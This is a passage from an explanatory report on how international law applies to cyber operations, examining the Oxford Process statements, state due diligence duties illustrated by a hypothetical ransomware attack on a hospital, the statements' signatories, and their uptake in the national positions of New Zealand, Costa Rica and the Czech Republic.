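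Human rights law demands more vigilance, because governments must actively look for threats to people within their jurisdiction. Lawyers disagree about how far that jurisdiction extends. Some human rights bodies would include people abroad whom a company based in the state foreseeably harms. The UN Human Rights Committee has gone further and focused on whether a state controls a person's enjoyment of the right. Many lawyers resist applying that test to duties to protect, since a government may have no power to act in another country. Coco and Dias reply that these duties only require a state to do what it can.

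In wartime, even states that are not fighting have a duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law. The warring parties have a separate duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks as far as practicable. For computer networks, this could mean separating military systems from civilian ones or taking a hospital's critical systems offline.

### An example: a locked hospital

Suppose criminals rent servers in state B and use them to lock the files of a hospital in state A. Neither state is at war, and B's government has no connection to the criminals.

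At first, B does not know about the attack. The Corfu Channel rule does not require it to search every server on its territory, so it has probably broken no duty if the servers gave no sign of trouble. Ignorance is a poor excuse, however, if B has no cybercrime law and nobody to receive reports of attacks. Coco and Dias argue that a state must have the basic laws and institutions it needs to learn of attacks. One scholar they cite would presume knowledge if the attack came from government-controlled systems, but that presumption would not cover servers rented from a private company.

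The no-harm principle adds little to A's case at this stage, because it excludes harm that B could not have foreseen. A also has duties to its own patients. If its health ministry knew that the hospital's defences were weak and did nothing, A may have violated human rights law before the criminals attacked. B owes those patients a similar duty only under one of the broader views of jurisdiction.

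Then A sends B the servers' addresses and evidence of the attack, which gives B the knowledge that the Corfu Channel rule requires. B must now do what it reasonably can, perhaps by ordering the hosting company to disconnect the servers, preserving evidence and opening an investigation. A country with few specialists might be able to do little more than pass on information, and Coco and Dias think that would be enough in many cases. If B acts promptly but the criminals move to servers elsewhere, B has complied even though the hospital's files are still locked.

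If B ignores the warning and the attack continues, B is responsible for its own failure to act. A may then consider countermeasures against B without proving that B was behind the attack. The no-harm principle would be slower, because A would first have to ask B to redress the damage and could call B's conduct unlawful only if B refused. A would therefore prefer the Corfu Channel rule if it could show that the attack was contrary to its rights. That should be easier to show for an attack on a hospital than for attacks on most other targets, but trying to show it could bring back the dispute over sovereignty and coercion that the first statement was written to avoid.

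The timing of the warning also matters. If A had learned a month earlier that the criminals were preparing an attack, Coco and Dias would already expect B to respond. The Tallinn Manual's experts would probably expect a response only if the attack was imminent.

### Objections to the patchwork

Coco and de Souza Dias name Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as rejecting or questioning a binding duty of this kind in cyberspace. They say that these sceptics are "overshadow[ed]" by the supporters, fifteen states that had endorsed some version of the duty. This is weak evidence of customary practice, because the supporters used different wording and most states were silent. Pomson also notes that published positions on cyber operations come mainly from Western governments, while custom requires practice from different regions.

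The better reply is that some duties in the patchwork come from treaties rather than custom. Even if the United Kingdom rejects a general due diligence rule, the European Convention on Human Rights still requires it to protect people within its jurisdiction. Such treaty duties are hard to deny, but they mostly protect a state's own population. A foreign hospital would most want to invoke the customary duties, which the sceptics dispute.

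Israel also objects that the analogy with pollution fails. Schondorf argued that a government usually controls or oversees a power plant, whereas cyberspace is largely private and decentralised. National computer emergency teams already share information, but they do so voluntarily. Coco and Dias can answer that governments routinely regulate private companies, and that human rights law requires governments to make businesses take care. This answer works for a hosting company with an office and a licence, but less well for an attack that passes through thousands of infected home computers.

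The authors respond to the problem of limited capacity by saying that the duty grows and shrinks with a state's means, above the minimum machinery that every state must set up. But they also say that what this minimum includes depends on a state's money and staff. A required result that varies with resources is hard to distinguish from a duty to make reasonable efforts, which is the loophole they wanted to close.

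The most troubling objection to a duty to prevent attacks is that it may lead governments to monitor everyone's traffic. The Tallinn Manual's experts gave privacy as one reason for rejecting a general duty of prevention. The Israeli government adds in *Israel’s approach on the Application of International Law to Cyberspace* that shutting down service providers' traffic could harm freedom of expression. Coco and Dias answer that any measure must comply with human rights law, and that the Corfu Channel rule does not require states to look for threats.

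That answer is correct but incomplete, because they also argue that a state with technology that can anticipate attacks must use it as far as possible. They cite China, under its Cybersecurity Law, as one example of a state that monitors cyber threats. They do not explain how a government should decide when monitoring has gone too far. A hospital's need for protection and a citizen's right to privacy can both be human rights claims, so an instruction to respect human rights is not enough to decide between them.

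### Background papers for the workshops

Dias also co-wrote papers for four later workshops, according to the contents list in ELAC's Compendium. The vaccine paper, written with Coco and Tsvetelina van Benthem, extended the idea of "protective obligations" to the stages of developing the Oxford vaccine. For the elections workshop, she and van Benthem examined online disinformation under human rights law, while Michael Schmitt wrote the general primer on foreign cyber interference.

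With Coco and van Benthem again, she examined whether the SolarWinds intrusion was "just" espionage or whether other rules of international law applied. In the 2022 article, she, Akande and Coco partly answered this by pointing out that companies, agencies and individuals had suffered financial losses and damage to their reputations, even if the intruders had breached only the confidentiality of data. She also wrote the paper on information operations with van Benthem and Duncan Hollis, which was the general legal paper for the workshop that led to the fourth statement. Steven Wheatley wrote separately on non-intervention, and Tilman Rodenhäuser on humanitarian law.

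## Who signed the statements, and did governments take them up?

More than a hundred international lawyers signed each Oxford Statement. Governments' national positions carry more legal weight than scholars' signatures, and at least three governments, New Zealand, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic, mention the Oxford Process or its statements in theirs. They agree with the signatories to very different degrees. Costa Rica adopts most of the legal reasoning behind the statements. The Czech Republic accepts a due diligence duty but sets a higher threshold for it, and New Zealand is not convinced that states have such a duty.

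### The signatories

The first statement began with 31 signatories, according to a workshop participant's account on the University of Essex website. By 10 June 2020 it had more than 120, according to *International lawyers* (2020), a news item from the Oxford Faculty of Law. ELAC let lawyers add their names after publication, and the totals in the Compendium are higher than those on ELAC's website.

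| Statement | Names on ELAC's website | Names in the Compendium |
|---|---|---|
| First: health care | 136 | 150 |
| Second: vaccine research | Over 100 | 106 |
| Third: elections | Over 160 | 173 |
| Fourth: information operations | 111 | 121 |
| Fifth: ransomware | 117 | 122 |

Neither the website's lists of signatories nor the Compendium's are complete. Kubo Mačák, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, is listed under the fifth statement on the website but not in the Compendium. The Compendium's lists contain 672 signatures from far fewer people, because about thirty lawyers signed all five statements, including Dias, Akande, Hollis, Coco and van Benthem. Harold Hongju Koh signed only the first three.

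Most signatories were academics, but some had held high office. Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, signed every statement except the second. Benjamin Ferencz, who had prosecuted Nazi war criminals at Nuremberg, signed the second, third and fourth. Laurent Gisel, who led the Red Cross's legal team on cyber operations, signed the first.

Michael Schmitt signed all five statements, even though he edited the Tallinn Manual, whose experts set a higher threshold for due diligence than the first statement does. He may have come to accept the lower threshold, or he may have thought the difference too small to withhold his name.

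A few signatories were serving officials. Tomohiro Mikanagi of Japan's foreign ministry signed all five statements, and Lucía Solano, a legal adviser at Colombia's mission to the United Nations, signed the fifth. O-Gon Kwon signed the first two while he was president of the International Criminal Court's assembly of member states. ELAC gives signatories' affiliations "for identification purposes only", so their signatures did not commit their governments or institutions. This distinction is particularly important for Mikanagi because Japan was also one of ELAC's sponsors.

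ELAC says that lawyers "from all continents" endorsed each statement, but the spread is very uneven. About half of the 150 names on the first list have American or British affiliations. Zhixiong Huang of Wuhan University, who signed the first statement, is the only person on any list who gives an affiliation in mainland China, and nobody gives a Russian one. Apart from the African Union's Commission on International Law, the only African institutions on the lists are South African, and the second list has no African institutions. Latin America is better represented, with signatories from universities in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru.

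Signatories' affiliations are a rough guide to nationality, since many international lawyers work abroad. Even so, the lists provide little evidence of opinion in Russia and China, whose governments had questioned whether humanitarian law should apply to cyber operations. The lists also omit lawyers who read a statement and rejected it.

### What a signature is worth

Agreement among scholars does not create international law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists the writings of highly qualified experts, alongside earlier judgments, as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. A judge may therefore use these writings as evidence of the rules, but the rules themselves must come from treaties, custom or general principles of law.

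Legal writing usually persuades through its reasoning, but the signatories left most of theirs out of the statements. Although the long list of names shows that the conclusions are not one professor's eccentric view, a judge who wanted the reasons would have to turn to the background papers, which the signatories did not sign. The signatories of the third statement seem to accept this limit, writing that "state practice that becomes accepted as customary international law" can further clarify and strengthen the law.

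Jack Kenny's case shows that a signature can be weak evidence of the underlying law. He signed the second statement as a research assistant at ELAC, and in 2021 he criticised the statements for avoiding sovereignty. Under the second statement's fifth point, states must act against malicious operations from their territory. Kenny (2023) later argued that due diligence in cyberspace is a voluntary norm and that there is too little state practice and opinio juris for a binding one. Like Coco and Dias, he holds that due diligence belongs to specific rules and is not a free-standing source of duties, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He may have changed his mind, or he may have signed because he agreed with the rest of the text.

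A government's national position is direct evidence of what that state believes the law to be. The signatories of the first statement asked governments to consider its rules when writing their national positions.

### Mentions at the United Nations

Governments had their first opportunity to take up the first statement on 22 May 2020, the day after it appeared, when Estonia held its informal Security Council meeting on cyber stability. The Essex account reports that several countries planned to mention the statement and that some had already done so while the meeting was still going on, including the Dominican Republic, which had helped to organise it.

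Estonia's ambassador later sent the Council a summary of the discussion, in which 52 countries and three international organisations took part. Jürgenson (2020), in *Letter dated 2 July 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Estonia*, recorded that several countries wanted more effort on due diligence, but he did not mention the Oxford Statement. This is only weak evidence that delegates ignored the Statement, because he did not name any other academic project on the law either.

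At a second informal meeting in August 2020, the acting assistant secretary-general of the UN's humanitarian office described the first two statements as part of important work on how international law applies. The office mentioned the Process again in a 2021 report on new technology in humanitarian action. That December, two UN under-secretaries-general welcomed the Process at an event held alongside the UN working group's meetings. Miguel de Serpa Soares, the UN's chief lawyer, said it was "of vital importance" to have venues such as the Oxford Process for discussing the law, but he did not endorse any particular rule.

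Much of this record comes from ELAC, which claimed in the Compendium that "hardly any" intergovernmental meeting on regulating cyberspace took place without a discussion of its work. Some of the outside praise comes from people close to the Process. The foundation ICT4Peace (2025) listed the Process among several "promising developments", but one of the foundation's advisers had signed the first statement and its vice president the fourth. The UN mentions show that diplomats and officials knew about the statements within months. They are not evidence that any government accepted the rules in them, and a UN official's approval cannot create opinio juris for a state.

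### New Zealand

New Zealand named the Oxford Statements in its national position of December 2020. In the updated version, *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), it lists them alongside the Tallinn Manual as expert discussions of the law, but does not claim to have relied on either.

New Zealand's position on hospitals leads to nearly the same result as the first statement. It says that a state might break the rule of non-intervention by deliberately causing significant damage to, or loss of function in, another country's health-care system. But it also requires an intention to take control of the matter away from the target state, which it would sometimes infer from the effects. The first statement's signatories asked only about consequences. If malware aimed at a bank spread to a foreign hospital and shut it down, the first statement would cover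 the case, but New Zealand would have difficulty calling it intervention. It might still find a breach of sovereignty, because it holds that states must not cause "significant harmful effects" on foreign territory by cyber means.

New Zealand's position on due diligence departs much further from the statements. The government is "not yet convinced" that a duty specific to cyberspace has become law. If such a duty did exist, the government thinks it should apply only to states that actually knew of the malicious activity, and should require them only to take reasonable steps to end it. The first statement also covers states that should have known, and requires states to try to prevent attacks as well as stop them.

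New Zealand had nearly five years to reconsider its position before updating it. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025) lists due diligence as one of three areas that changed. The government still had doubts about a binding duty, but added that it would expect a state to respond appropriately, within its means, to a credible warning about an unlawful act from its territory.

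If criminals used rented servers to lock a foreign hospital's files and the victim's government sent a warning, New Zealand would therefore expect much the same of the state hosting the servers as Coco and Dias would. If that state did nothing, however, Coco and Dias would call it a breach and allow countermeasures. New Zealand could complain or take unfriendly but lawful steps, but not countermeasures, because without a binding duty there would be no breach to justify them.

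### Costa Rica

Costa Rica published its position in 2023, a year after ransomware attacks had disrupted its finance, social security and health services. The government says academic projects "such as the Tallinn Manual, the Oxford Process, and the Cyber Law Toolkit" guided its work. It cites the fifth statement, on ransomware, and the third, on elections, when it explains due diligence. It cites the fourth when it discusses encouraging violations of humanitarian law.

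Costa Rica's general approach matches Akande, Coco and Dias's argument that international law applies to cyberspace by default. It holds that international law applies to information technology "in its entirety", as to every other technology. It starts from the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons and extends the same logic from the law of war to all international law, which is the step that the opinion supports least well. In paragraph 8, it says that practice and opinio juris specific to cyberspace "can be useful in fleshing out" how the law applies, so it does not treat them as a condition for applying an existing rule. It adds that voluntary norms complement existing law and do not replace it.

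The match with Coco and Dias's patchwork of duties is closer still. Paragraph 26 describes due diligence as a flexible standard of reasonable care found in several rules. Costa Rica then goes through the same four sets of duties in the same order as Coco and Dias: the Corfu Channel rule, the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, human rights law and humanitarian law. It agrees with them on several disputed points:

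- A state can breach the Corfu Channel rule if it should have known of an operation, but only if the harm then happens.
- States need not monitor everything, but they must put basic protective measures in place, such as cybercrime laws and an emergency response team.
- The duty to prevent harm across borders covers non-physical harm, including harm to individuals from disinformation.
- Human rights duties can extend to people abroad if a state has effective control over their enjoyment of a right.

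Costa Rica's point about disinformation matters most because it concerns the least secure part of the patchwork. The fourth statement leaves a gap on disinformation spread from one country into another. Costa Rica's view would fill that gap where the disinformation caused significant harm, even if it violated no right of the second state. One government cannot create a customary rule, but its published view is some of the opinio juris that Coco and Dias lacked on this point.

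Costa Rica also goes further than the statements do on the copying of data. It argues that malware inside a system still threatens the system's integrity, much as security specialists had told the vaccine workshop. It concludes that cyber espionage may sometimes violate sovereignty. Its footnote cites the Compendium's report on the supply-chain workshop. New Zealand disagrees, saying that sovereignty does not prohibit "pure espionage".

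None of Costa Rica's 110 footnotes mentions Dias. Costa Rica bases its description of due diligence on a 2016 report by an International Law Association study group, which had already called due diligence a standard found in different areas of law, so that part of the match could have come from the older report. The full sequence of duties, applied to cyber operations, is harder to explain by that report alone. Costa Rica also cites the Compendium as a whole, which opens with the blog post on default application and reprints the due diligence paper that Coco and Dias wrote for the first workshop, so officials who consulted it had access to both arguments.

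### The Czech Republic

The Czech Republic's 2024 *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* cites three Oxford Statements, each under a rule that the government considers binding. Attacks on Czech hospitals in 2020 had helped to prompt the first workshop.

The Czech government cites the fifth statement in discussing sovereignty and gives the example of ransomware that stops a government from paying pensions. Pension systems are not among the five kinds of target that the statement singles out, so its signatories left that case to the disputed rules. The Czech government holds that sovereignty is a rule in itself and that such an attack violates it. Costa Rica reaches a similar result through the rule of non-intervention, which it thinks ransomware can violate by interfering with public services, including education.

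The second citation is to the third statement. The Czech government says that a state violates the principle of non-intervention if it manipulates election results by cyber means. This position is much narrower than the third statement, which also forbids operations that undermine public confidence in a result.

The third citation is to the first statement, but the Czech government departs from that statement. In the government's view, a state has to exercise due diligence only if another state suffers "serious adverse consequences", for example to its medical facilities. The first statement does not require the harm to be serious. If criminals disabled a clinic's appointment system for a morning, the first statement would require the state they operated from to do what it feasibly could, but on the Czech view that state would probably have no such obligation.

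The Czech wording resembles the Tallinn Manual's rule on due diligence, although the phrase "serious adverse consequences" also appears in the first statement's ban on states' own operations. The Czech government says elsewhere that states must take reasonable measures to prevent potential harm, though the word "suffers" might suggest that a state can wait until the damage has happened. It agrees with the first statement that the duty covers a state that should have known of an attack.

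The Czech government also differs from Coco and Dias in method. It treats due diligence as an obligation "in its own right", whereas they thought lawyers should examine several rules instead of looking for a single one. The government says that the definition of coercion has not fully settled and that further state practice and opinio juris "are therefore needed". Akande and his co-authors accept that practice can clarify details, but whether the rule of non-intervention applies at all depends on coercion. If the meaning of coercion must wait for more practice, applying the rule by default leaves many cases undecided.

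The Czech Republic and Costa Rica both cite the Process with approval but disagree about disinformation. Costa Rica thinks that false information affecting a country's health policies may be a prohibited intervention. The Czech government says that propaganda is not a prohibited intervention unless it breaks another specific rule, such as the ban on inciting genocide. Both views fit the fourth statement, which leaves that question open.

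### From citation to influence

The table sets out how each government refers to the Process and what it thinks a state must do about attacks from its territory.

| Government | Reference to the Process | When a state must act |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Names the statements among expert discussions | No settled legal duty, but an expectation that states will respond to a credible warning |
| Costa Rica | Says that it was "guided by" the Process among other projects; cites three statements and the Compendium | When it knows or should know of an act contrary to another state's rights |
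| Czech Republic | Names the Process among projects reflected in its position; cites three statements | When it knows or should know of an unlawful operation and the target suffers "serious adverse consequences" |

A citation proves that officials knew of a text, but they may have added the citation after making up their minds. All three Czech footnotes to the statements begin with "See also", which lawyers normally use to point to further reading rather than to the authority for a claim. New Zealand named the statements but rejected one of their main conclusions.

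Shared wording can also mislead, because governments copy from one another. The introduction to the Czech position lists the views of states, the Red Cross, the Tallinn Manual, the Oxford Process and the Cyber Law Toolkit in the same order as Costa Rica's and in almost the same words. Czech officials may have taken the sentence from Costa Rica's position, published the year before, or both governments may have used the same template. This general acknowledgement of the Process is therefore weaker evidence than the footnotes on particular points.

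The case that the Process influenced a government is strongest for Costa Rica, which acknowledges the Process's guidance, cites the volume that contains the arguments, and reaches similar conclusions in a similar order. Showing that the Process caused a government to adopt a view would require further evidence, such as an earlier draft with a different position or an official's account of why the position changed, and the published positions contain neither.

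The ideas could also have reached Costa Rica through the Organization of American States, for which ELAC had taught courses. Costa Rica cites a 2022 report on cyberspace by the organisation's Inter-American Juridical Committee. Hollis had served on that committee. Its rapporteur on the subject, Mariana Salazar Albornoz, had signed four of the five Oxford Statements.
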